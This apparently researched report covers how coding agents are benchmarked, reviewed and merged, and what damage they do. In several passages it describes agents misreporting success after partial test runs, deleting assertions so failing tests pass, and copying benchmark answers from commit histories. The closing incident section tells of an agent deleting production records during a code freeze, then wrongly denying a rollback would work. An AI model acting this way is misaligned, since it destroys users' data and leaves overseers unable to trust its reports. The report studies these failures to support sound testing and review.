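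Agents need to be able to ask questions partway through a task, not just at the start, because some questions only come up once they have seen the code or data. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and its success rate improved too.

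An agent with a question about a ticket should first look for the answer in the code, tests and documentation. If it can't find the answer there and a wrong guess would change what users get, it should ask. In ticket 412, the tests already show that exported files end with a newline, so asking about that would waste the maintainer's time. But suppose one maintainer comments that the last row should always appear, and another wants the library to reject files without a final newline because the download may have been cut off. The agent should then ask which behavior to implement, because it can't find that out from the code.

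An agent running in a terminal can ask the maintainer and wait for an answer. A cloud agent can stop and post the question, or open a draft pull request that states its assumption at the top. With Copilot on GitHub, the maintainer should answer on the pull request rather than on the original issue.

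## Testing whether an agent can do the work

The maintainer can learn little from one good run on ticket 412 about how the agent will do on the next twenty tickets. To estimate how often an agent succeeds, researchers give it old tickets whose fixes they already know and score its changes automatically. A benchmark is a set of such tasks with a fixed scoring method.

### How an old ticket becomes a test

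Most ticket-based benchmarks follow the design of *SWE-bench* (2023), by Jimenez and colleagues, which has 2,294 tasks from GitHub issues in 12 Python repositories. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes how the builders selected the tasks and how the scoring works:

1. The builders find a merged pull request that has a linked issue and changes the project's tests.
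2. They restore the repository to its state before the fix.
3. They run the pull request's tests on the old and the fixed code, and keep the task only if the fix turns failing tests into passing ones.
4. The agent receives the issue and the old code, but not the tests.
5. A program applies the agent's patch and runs the tests.

A patch also has to pass regression tests, which succeed both before and after the original fix, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

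Suppose someone turned ticket 412 into such a task. A patch that only deletes `[:-1]` would fail the regression tests because it adds an empty row. A patch that replaces `split_rows` with a new function named `read_rows` could fix the bug and still fail, because the hidden test calls `split_rows` by name.

### Strict tests and leaked answers

Some SWE-bench tests rejected valid fixes, so OpenAI commissioned a review. Three experts looked at each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers of leading models widely reported scores on it.

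In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using Verified. It had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the ticket never mentioned. For example, the tests for a task from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears only in the original fix. Other tests covered work outside the task. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the task described only one.

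The models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for a task from the web framework Django when given a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could recite parts of original fixes.

OpenAI's 59.4% corresponds to 82 flawed tasks. An agent that failed all of them could score at most 84% on the full 500, which is a rough limit on what an agent could score honestly. But Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to Agentpedia, a reference site for coding tools, so the model passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have guessed some of the missing details from the surrounding code, but it probably also remembered some of the original fixes.

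OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and many of the tasks would take a professional hours or days. The builders published the tasks from 11 repositories, withheld those from another 12 and licensed private code from startups for the remaining 18. When the benchmark launched, widely used models scored below 45%. On the 731 public tasks, the best score then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

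On 8 July 2026, OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI-assisted reviewers judged 27.4% of the public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. The tests were often too strict, but some were weak enough to let incomplete fixes pass, and the engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

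Models can also find the answers during the test. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Faulty tests are hard to avoid when builders take tasks from project histories. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a similar collection for training, and found tests that reject valid fixes in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks. For each suspected fault, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the ticket but differed from the original fix in the disputed detail. If the tests rejected that patch, the fault was real. A team can check its own tests the same way.

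### Whether maintainers would accept a passing patch

Even a sound test checks only what the code does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked whether maintainers would also accept the patches that pass the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch.

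The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance scores 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug.

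The agents were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. However, METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports a similar gap for newer models. The benchmark gives one score for working code and a lower one that also counts design quality:

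| Model | Working code | Working code with good design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when only working code is scored, but last when design is scored too. Part of the design score comes from an AI judge, so it is less direct evidence than METR's reviews. Still, a team that chose a model by test results alone could easily choose the wrong one for its maintainers.

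### What has replaced SWE-bench Pro

No single benchmark has taken over. Three newer ones address different weaknesses.

To try to prevent leaked solutions, the startup Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks in **DeepSWE** from scratch for 91 open-source repositories, so no public fixes exist. According to Epoch AI, a research group, agents work without internet access, and hand-written checks test what the code does instead of how it does it. When DeepSWE appeared, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model, although the leading models had been close together on SWE-bench Pro (VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*). However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that some of DeepSWE's hidden tests accepted only one solution and failed work that was equally valid or more careful.

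**FrontierCode** tests whether a patch is good enough to merge. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from repositories they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. A patch that misses an essential requirement scores zero, and other patches earn points for quality. Some requirements are unstated but follow from the code. For example, if a ticket describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related function, the agent should fix both. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and tests its own model on the benchmark.

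**Real-SWE** tests agents on private company code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks, such as correcting the tax on invoices. The agent gets brief instructions and access to services that can include GitHub and a connector for Linear. Real-SWE comes closest to the work in this report's example, but ten tasks are too few for a precise score.

The table gives recent results, with the source of each score in the last column:

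| Benchmark | Claude Fable's score | Other scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Fable 5.1: 81.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64.6% | Anthropic |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2: 74.3% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 75.5%; Claude Fable 5.1: 67.4% | LLM Reference's *DeepSWE v1.1*; Anthropic |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2: 49.1% | GPT-6 Astra: 42.8%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 41.1% | Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* |
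| Real-SWE | Claude Fable 5.1: 38.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 33.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 16.2% | Specific Labs |

Fable 5.1 solved about four-fifths of the SWE-bench Pro tasks but fewer than two-fifths of the Real-SWE tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one cause, and a team cannot assume that either figure applies to its own tickets.

### How clean tickets and settings affect the score

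SWE-bench includes only issues that led to a merged fix. An agent therefore never has to recognize a duplicate, decline a request or conclude that the reported behavior is correct. SWE-bench Pro also adds context to its tickets so that agents can solve them. Real tickets often lack such details, and in experiments by Trinh and colleagues, success rates fell sharply when agents had to ask for missing facts.

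The host and its settings also affect scores. Datacurve's public DeepSWE ranking runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, but Moonshot tested its own Kimi model in Claude Code, so their results are not directly comparable. Time limits, memory and processors can change scores too, which is why the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware. Safety filters can also have an effect. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 60.9%.

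Models often have an effort setting that controls how long they work on a problem. Franzen reports that running Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0 cost an average of $6.72 per task at high effort and $44.70 at maximum, but the maximum setting scored lower than the setting just below it. Anthropic saw a similar decline with Fable 5.1 on an earlier version of the benchmark. At higher effort, the model got more tasks right but also made unrequested changes, such as editing a documentation page or adding a CI job. FrontierCode counts any change outside the task's scope as a failure, even a helpful one.

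### Testing the use of connectors

Coding benchmarks mostly check a patch, but a test of connectors also has to check what the agent did in other systems. Suppose a test tracker contains 40 tickets, three of which are duplicates of ticket 412. The agent has to use the tracker's connector to close the duplicates and link them to the original, with several irrelevant connectors also available. Instead of relying on the agent's report of success, a script then reads the tracker to confirm that the three tickets have the right status and links and that the other 37 are unchanged.

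Many tasks in connector benchmarks ask the agent to find information rather than change data, and that information may change over time. *MCP-Universe* (2025) covers six domains with 11 real connectors. According to *MCP-Atlas* (2026), *MCP-Universe* combines format checks, comparisons with fixed answers and comparisons with answers that the grader looks up during the test.

*MCP-Atlas* has 1,000 tasks, 36 real connectors and 220 tools. Each task includes plausible but unnecessary tools, because earlier studies found that trouble finding the right tool was a main cause of failure. Long sequences of calls and evidence scattered across several sources also make the tasks harder. According to Agentpedia, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.3% on this benchmark and 61.7% on Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks across 32 applications.

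*MCPMark* (2025) ran tasks four times and reported three success rates. In one of its environments, two OpenAI models had these results:

| Model | Average run | At least one of four runs | All four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | 42.0% | 50.0% | 32.1% |
| o3 | 24.1% | 46.4% | 7.1% |

Both models are old, but the table shows why the number of attempts matters. With four attempts, o3 appears almost as capable as GPT-5, but it was much less reliable, and a team that runs an agent once per ticket would notice the difference. Retries help only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Benchmarks use hidden tests for this, but a maintainer with four different patches for ticket 412 has to review them.

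### From one step to a whole task

An agent that usually gets each step right can still fail most tasks. Suppose a task has five steps: read the ticket, find the code, edit it, test it and update the tracker. If the agent succeeds at each step 85% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five succeed is:

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44

The agent completes only 44% of the tasks. To complete 85%, it would need to succeed at each step about 97% of the time.

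Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the ticket will probably also edit the wrong code, so failures cluster in the same runs and the overall success rate can be higher than 44%. Agents can also correct mistakes. If this one noticed and repaired half of its errors, its success rate would rise to 92.5% at each step and 68% overall. Running the tests is useful partly because it gives the agent a chance to find and fix its errors. With an email or a public comment, people may read the mistake before the agent can correct it.

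A benchmark that tests tool calls separately cannot predict how many tickets an agent will finish. The test has to cover the whole task, including the final state of the code and the tracker.

### A trial on the team's own tickets

A team can build a small benchmark from tasks it has already done. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI did this. All six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, fell short of the standard it expects of employees.

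For the CSV library, a trial could work as follows:

1. **Sample the tickets.** The maintainer picks 30 closed tickets at random from the kinds of work the agent would do. A few should be duplicates or requests that the project declined, so that the right result is no code change. Recent tickets are better, because the model is less likely to have seen their fixes in training.
2. **Freeze the repository.** For each ticket, the maintainer makes a copy of the code from just before the fix, with the package versions of that time. The copy must not contain later commits, branches or tags. The ticket should include only the comments that existed at that point, and the agent should have no internet access through which it could find the fix.
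3. **Check the tests.** The tests should fail on the old code and pass on the accepted fix. They should also pass on a different valid fix, which shows that they do not depend on one person's choice of names.
4. **Set up a test tracker.** The agent works with copies of the tickets and a credential that cannot reach the real project.
5. **Repeat the runs.** Each ticket gets three fresh runs with the same model, host, instruction file, effort setting and spending limit. The agent sees nothing from its earlier attempts.
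6. **Grade blind.** A reviewer who did not run the trial decides whether to merge each patch that passes the tests. The original human patches go into the same pile, without names or other signs of who wrote them. As METR found, reviewers may reject some of these too.
7. **Record costs and side effects.** A script compares the repository and tracker before and after each run. It lists edits to unrelated files, extra comments, and tickets that the agent closed or changed without being asked. The team also records the bill, the running time, and how long the review took.

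The maintainer should decide what result would be good enough before seeing any scores. Otherwise it is tempting to excuse failures after the fact.

Suppose the 90 runs cost $3 each, 60 patches pass the tests and the reviewer accepts 45. The success rate is 50%, and the model cost per accepted patch is $6 ($270 ÷ 45). If each of the 60 reviews takes ten minutes, review adds about 13 minutes of the team's time per accepted patch. A cheaper model may cost more overall if it produces more patches that reviewers reject.

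The 45 successes could come from 15 tickets that the agent solved every time, or from 30 tickets that it solved once or twice each. If they come from 15 tickets, the maintainer can look for what those tickets have in common and assign the agent similar ones. If they come from 30, the agent's result on any one of those tickets is close to a coin toss, so the agent is a poor choice for unattended runs.

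Thirty tickets give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. If the rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about ±18 percentage points. Running the agent more times on each ticket helps measure its consistency, but the team needs more tickets to learn how well it handles the rest of the project's work. When comparing two models or hosts, the team should give both the same tickets so that neither gets an easier set by chance.

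## Reviewing and merging the agent's changes

A trial may show that maintainers would accept half of an agent's patches, but someone still has to review each pull request to find out whether that patch is acceptable.

### A procedure for the reviewer

The agent's pull request changes `rows.py` and one test file. The reviewer can check it in this order:

1. Compare the change with the ticket. The reviewer reads ticket 412 before the agent's description and decides what a fix should do: exports keep the last row, and files that end with a newline export as before. A fluent description can make the wrong fix look right.
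2. Read the tests before the code. The sample text in the new test should lack a final newline, and the expected result should match the ticket. The agent should not have deleted or loosened any older test.
3. Look for edits outside the task. Only the two expected files should appear in the list of changes. The reviewer also searches for other uses of `split_rows`, because the import code calls it too and will now behave differently.
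4. Rerun the checks independently of the agent. The new test should fail on the old code. On the new code, the whole suite should pass.
5. Examine any change to dependencies or CI files. A new package brings in code that the pull request does not show, and an edited CI file can skip tests or give a job more access. The fix for ticket 412 needs neither, so the reviewer should ask why they are there.
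6. Name one person who answers for the merge. That person should be able to explain why the fix works, and will handle the bug reports if it does not.

For step 4, the reviewer can use a fresh copy of the repository that has the agent's branch as `fix-412`:

```
git switch --detach main
git checkout fix-412 -- tests/test_rows.py
pytest tests/test_rows.py     # the new test should fail
git reset --hard
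git switch fix-412
pytest                        # everything should pass
```

The second command copies only the agent's test file into the old code. These commands should be run in a fresh copy of the repository because `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted work. The last command runs code that the agent wrote, so it should not have access to any credentials.

The reviewer should also try inputs that the tests leave out, such as an empty file and a file with a blank last line. For each of these files, `split_rows` returns the same rows before and after the fix.

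### What happens to agents' pull requests

Many projects review agents' work much less carefully than this. Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes the first release, which had 456,535 pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a later version with 932,791, from Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars. The agents opened these between December 2024 and July 2025, so the results come from much older models than those now in use.

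Russo (2026) reports in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that only 39.7% of the pull requests in this subset drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's. Of the merged ones, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. Of the 316 repositories Russo checked, only seven had a stated policy on AI-written changes in force when an agent's pull request arrived.

In July 2026, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, published a comparison of the five agents. They started from AIDev's popular Python repositories and collected closed pull requests up to 20 November 2025, which gave them 9,428 by agents in 489 repositories. The raw merge rates below follow from their counts. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model that estimates how each agent would do in a typical repository:

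| Agent | Repositories | Pull requests | Raw merge rate | Adjusted merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 274 | 6,057 | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 50 | 219 | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Copilot | 123 | 1,259 | 69.4% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 52 | 541 | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 50 | 1,355 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

Human pull requests had a raw merge rate of about 85%.

The study compares the agents with odds ratios. The odds of a merge are the chance that the project merges a pull request divided by the chance that it rejects it. For Claude Code they are 84.3 ÷ 15.7, or about 5.4, and for Codex 73.5 ÷ 26.5, or about 2.8. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.9. (This does not mean that projects merge Claude Code's pull requests 1.9 times as often.) Each cell below compares the agent on the left with the agent at the top:

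| | Codex | Cursor | Copilot | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.93 (not significant) | 3.02 | 3.63 | 7.10 |
| Codex | | 1.57 (not significant) | 1.88 | 3.68 |
| Cursor | | | 1.20 (not significant) | 2.35 |
| Copilot | | | | 1.96 (not significant) |

### Why merge rates do not rank the agents

Codex has the highest raw merge rate, but Claude Code overtakes it after the adjustment. The choice of repositories can change the ranking in this way. Suppose one repository merges 95% of all agent pull requests and another merges 40%, whichever agent wrote them. An agent that sends 90 pull requests to the first and 10 to the second has a merge rate of 89.5%, while an equally good agent that does the reverse has a rate of 45.5%.

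Repositories differ widely in how often they accept agents' changes. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents' performance fixes, which are changes meant to make software run faster or use less memory or other resources. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Russo compared agent and human pull requests in the same 280 repositories and found that rejection rates varied more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for people's.

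The adjustment by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues accounts for the repository but not for who merges the pull request. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, so someone else has to merge them. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually work through the account of the developer who started them. In the sample of performance fixes, that developer merged 81% to 95% of these agents' merged pull requests, depending on the agent. Developers can also discard a bad result before it becomes a pull request, in which case it never counts as a rejection.

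The agents also get different work. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Copilot typically starts from an assigned issue, while developers give Devin work through Slack or a web page. Based on counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), bug fixes make up 40% of Copilot's pull requests in the AIDev subset and 20% of Codex's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that projects merge documentation and CI changes more readily than new functions.

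A pull request counted as rejected may have been closed without anyone judging it. Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity, and Qi and colleagues found 37 such closures among its performance fixes.

The data are too limited to support Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' reading of Claude Code's adjusted rate as a sign of stronger performance. The rate is based on 219 pull requests, and the model doesn't account for the type of task, the size of the change or the person who merged it. A team choosing an agent would learn more from a trial on its own tickets.

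### Why projects reject agents' changes

Rejections could teach a team what its agent does badly, but most of them come without an explanation. Qi and colleagues had 1,105 closed performance fixes by six agents, the five above and Google's Jules. Projects merged 57% and rejected 480. In 61% of the rejections, nobody stated a reason. The most common stated reasons were:

- inactivity (9%, almost all from Devin's automatic message)
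- a regression or incorrect code (8%)
- a design the maintainers did not want (6%)
- doubt about the claimed improvement (6%)
- another change that made the fix unnecessary (5%)

Performance fixes may be unusual in how often they are rejected without a visible reason. Qi and colleagues cite an earlier study of 717 closed agent pull requests of all kinds, which found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections.

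Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected cases, though asking can lead to a quick decision. In one such case, Copilot had changed ten files of a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim to store values that the program kept looking up. A reviewer asked what this would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and the project closed the pull request four hours after it opened.

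After controlling for the agent and the repository's history, Qi and colleagues found that the cause of the slowness and the presence of tests or measurements made no detectable difference to whether a fix was merged. The share of deleted lines did make a difference, at 26% of changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones. Projects therefore seem to prefer fixes that replace code to fixes that add a new layer on top. This is only an association, and an agent would not improve its odds by deleting more lines for the sake of it.

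### Merged fixes that don't work

Qi and colleagues also tested whether 30 merged fixes delivered the claimed speedup. They timed the old and new code at three workload sizes, with 12 runs per version at each size. Eighteen fixes achieved the claimed speedup, and three were faster but by less than claimed. The other nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behavior on inputs that their tests did not cover.

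Reviewers can miss such a fault even in a small change. Codex changed 19 lines of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, so that zooming would reuse stored data instead of computing it again. The project's owner, who had started the agent, merged the fix after four minutes without a comment. But the new code compares the audio with a field that it never sets, so the program still recomputes the data every time.

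Of the rejected fixes that reported a measurement, 23 could be run. Six roughly matched their claims, four were faster by less than half the claimed gain, and 13 did not show the claimed improvement. In several cases the agent's new tests also passed on the old code, so they could not detect the problem the fix was meant to remove. The reviewer's rerun in step 4 is meant to catch this.

These figures do not show that rejected fixes are worse than merged ones, because Qi and colleagues chose merged fixes that were easy to measure and judged the two groups by different rules. Performance fixes are also hard to review, because ordinary tests check results and not speed. The test for ticket 412 checks the behavior the reporter asked for, so a merge there would be better evidence that the fix works, provided somebody read the test.

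### More changes for each reviewer

Careful review takes time, and agents increase the number of changes that need it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the goal.

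The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because it also had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. The company coped mainly by handing review to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
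| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers may be commenting less on both because they have less time for each change.

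He and colleagues can't attribute the whole doubling to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer first used an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as the goal. The remaining gain was about 1.5-fold at the level of use in April 2026. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive developers may use them more. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, so other companies should probably expect smaller gains.

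More pull requests need not mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. These are the estimated effects of using code completion, interactive agents and autonomous agents together:

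| Activity | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. Their figures fit that explanation but do not prove it. For example, a project that publishes a version every month would show more commits but the same number of releases even if its reviewers kept up easily. The matching makes the two groups similar in past activity, but it cannot rule out that developers adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. The study also found no rise in the total use of new apps in four large marketplaces. Its data do not cover enterprise software, which the company studied by He and colleagues sells, or programs that companies build only for their own use.

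### What reverts leave out

At the company that doubled its pull requests, the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the measure is weak because the share can fall while the number of reverts rises. He et al. estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold. A developer who went from 20 pull requests and one revert a month to 36 and 1.4 would have 40% more reverts, even though the share fell from 5% to 3.9%.

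Developers also repair most faults with a further change and leave the original in place. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), Xia and Miller followed every line of code that people and agents added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. When a later commit changed or removed a line, they classified the purpose of that commit. The table shows how much more often this happened to agents' lines than to human lines in the same repository and type of file:

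| Reason for the later change | Difference for agents' lines | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any | +11% | −15% to +45% |
| Bug fix | +51% | +6% to +116% |
| Revert | +42% | −43% to +254% |

Agents' lines needed more bug fixes than human lines, although projects did not clearly change them more often overall. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. The result for reverts is too uncertain to show a difference, so a team that counted only reverts could have missed the difference in bug fixes.

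Security scanners also reported more problems in agents' commits than in human commits. Agents' commits introduced 1.51 times as many high-severity warnings per line of source code changed, and the ratio for known vulnerabilities in dependencies was 1.10. Some of the warnings may be false alarms.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found a more favorable result when they compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely, and the differences were mostly insignificant. Their sample contains only Python projects and ends six months earlier than Xia and Miller's, and they counted pull requests rather than lines. Both studies miss bugs that nobody has found, and some of the "human" code in both probably came from AI tools that left no trace. It is still unclear whether agents' merged code has more bugs than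 people's, but Xia and Miller's line-by-line results are a reason to keep monitoring code after the merge.

Xia and Miller also found that when the share of pull requests a project merged without review was ten percentage points higher, later commits changed agents' lines about 6% more often, relative to human lines. Projects that skip review may be careless in other ways too. Together, the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained only 6% of the differences between projects.

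The CSV library's maintainer could keep a list of the agent's merged pull requests and check after six months which ones later needed a bug fix. The list could also record how long each review took and whether anyone besides the person who started the agent had read the change. These figures take more work to collect than counts of merges and reverts, but they would show whether the agent saves the project any time.

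### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a pull request and posts comments, as a human reviewer would. It costs little and can respond within minutes, so it is an obvious answer to the shortage of reviewers. He et al. show how quickly a company can come to depend on one, but they did not measure what it caught. They also note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such tools.

Qi and colleagues showed Claude Opus 40 pairs of performance fixes and asked which fix in each pair it would merge. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. They gave the model the descriptions and parts of the code, but not the outcomes. It chose the merged fix in 33 pairs. It often counted new caches, options or helper modules against a fix, and it rated 14 of the rejected fixes' descriptions as exaggerated, compared with seven of the merged fixes' descriptions.

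An AI reviewer can therefore probably point out needless code and inflated claims. But the experiment does not show that the model would have noticed the unset field in wavesurfer.js. Choosing the better of two fixes is easier than finding the fault in one, and the maintainers' decision is a poor standard of correctness because some of the fixes they merged did not work.

A reviewer built on the same model as the coding agent may also repeat the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent had fixed ticket 412 in `export.py` alone, because the ticket mentions only exports. The reviewer reads the same ticket, so it may well make the same assumption and find the fix complete. Any faults left in a pull request are also ones the model missed while writing and testing, so they are likely to be the kind it is bad at noticing.

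Suppose 20 of 100 pull requests contain a fault and a first reviewer finds ten of them. If a second reviewer finds half of the rest, independently of the first, five remain. If it misses the same faults as the first, ten remain. A team can test how often real models miss the same faults by planting known faults in old pull requests and comparing what different reviewers find.

Using a different model for the review should help, although models from different companies are trained on much of the same public code. It should also help to start the reviewer in a fresh context with the ticket and the changed code, and to withhold the coding agent's explanation until the reviewer has assessed the change. A reviewer that reports a fault should supply a test that fails because of it, so that a person can check the claim without trusting either model.

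An AI review is most useful before the human review, when the agent can still fix simple mistakes without taking up the maintainer's time. It should not count as the approval that a protected branch requires, partly because an attacker can write text in a pull request to mislead the AI reviewer. A project that merges some changes without human review should decide in advance which kinds to allow, such as spelling corrections in the documentation. A maintainer should read the fix for ticket 412 because it changes a function that both exports and imports depend on.

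## Limiting damage from the agent's own mistakes

A reviewer can reject a bad pull request before it does any harm. Review comes too late for what the agent does while it works, such as deleting a file or closing a ticket, and this damage needs no attacker. An agent working on ticket 412 could:

- misread the ticket and change exports that already work
- run `git reset --hard` and discard the maintainer's uncommitted work
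- rewrite functions that the ticket does not mention
- remove an assertion, the line in a test that states the expected result, so that a failing test passes
- close an unrelated ticket as a duplicate
- report that all tests pass after running only some of them

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes two causes of such damage. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using an access credential it happened to find. An agent can also misjudge what a command affects, for example by treating a shared branch as its own. Telling the agent to stay within the task may prevent overeagerness, but it does not correct a wrong assumption about who owns a branch.

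Agents falsely report success often enough that a maintainer should not rely on their summaries. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) classifies the errors in 150 Claude Code sessions on benchmark tasks. It counts 61 cases in which the agent ran only part of the tests and reported success, and 12 patches that changed too much, 11 of them in sessions that failed to solve the task.

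An agent's own test can also pass when the code is wrong. In one run described in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), OpenCode reported that its one test passed, but the code failed all three hidden tests. The same study checks for weakened tests by looking for assertions removed from existing test files, new markers that skip a test, and code that passes the agent's tests but fails the original ones. A team could run these checks in CI with little effort.

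### Three incidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent of Replit, a platform for creating and hosting software. The app's development and live versions shared one database, which the agent could change. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and the agent's instructions included eleven warnings in capitals, according to SaaStr. After some database queries returned nothing, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then incorrectly said that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually, Fortune (2025) reported.

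Within 72 hours, Replit announced separate development and live databases, easier restoration, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit says the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy. SaaStr noted that these changes still do not enforce a code freeze.

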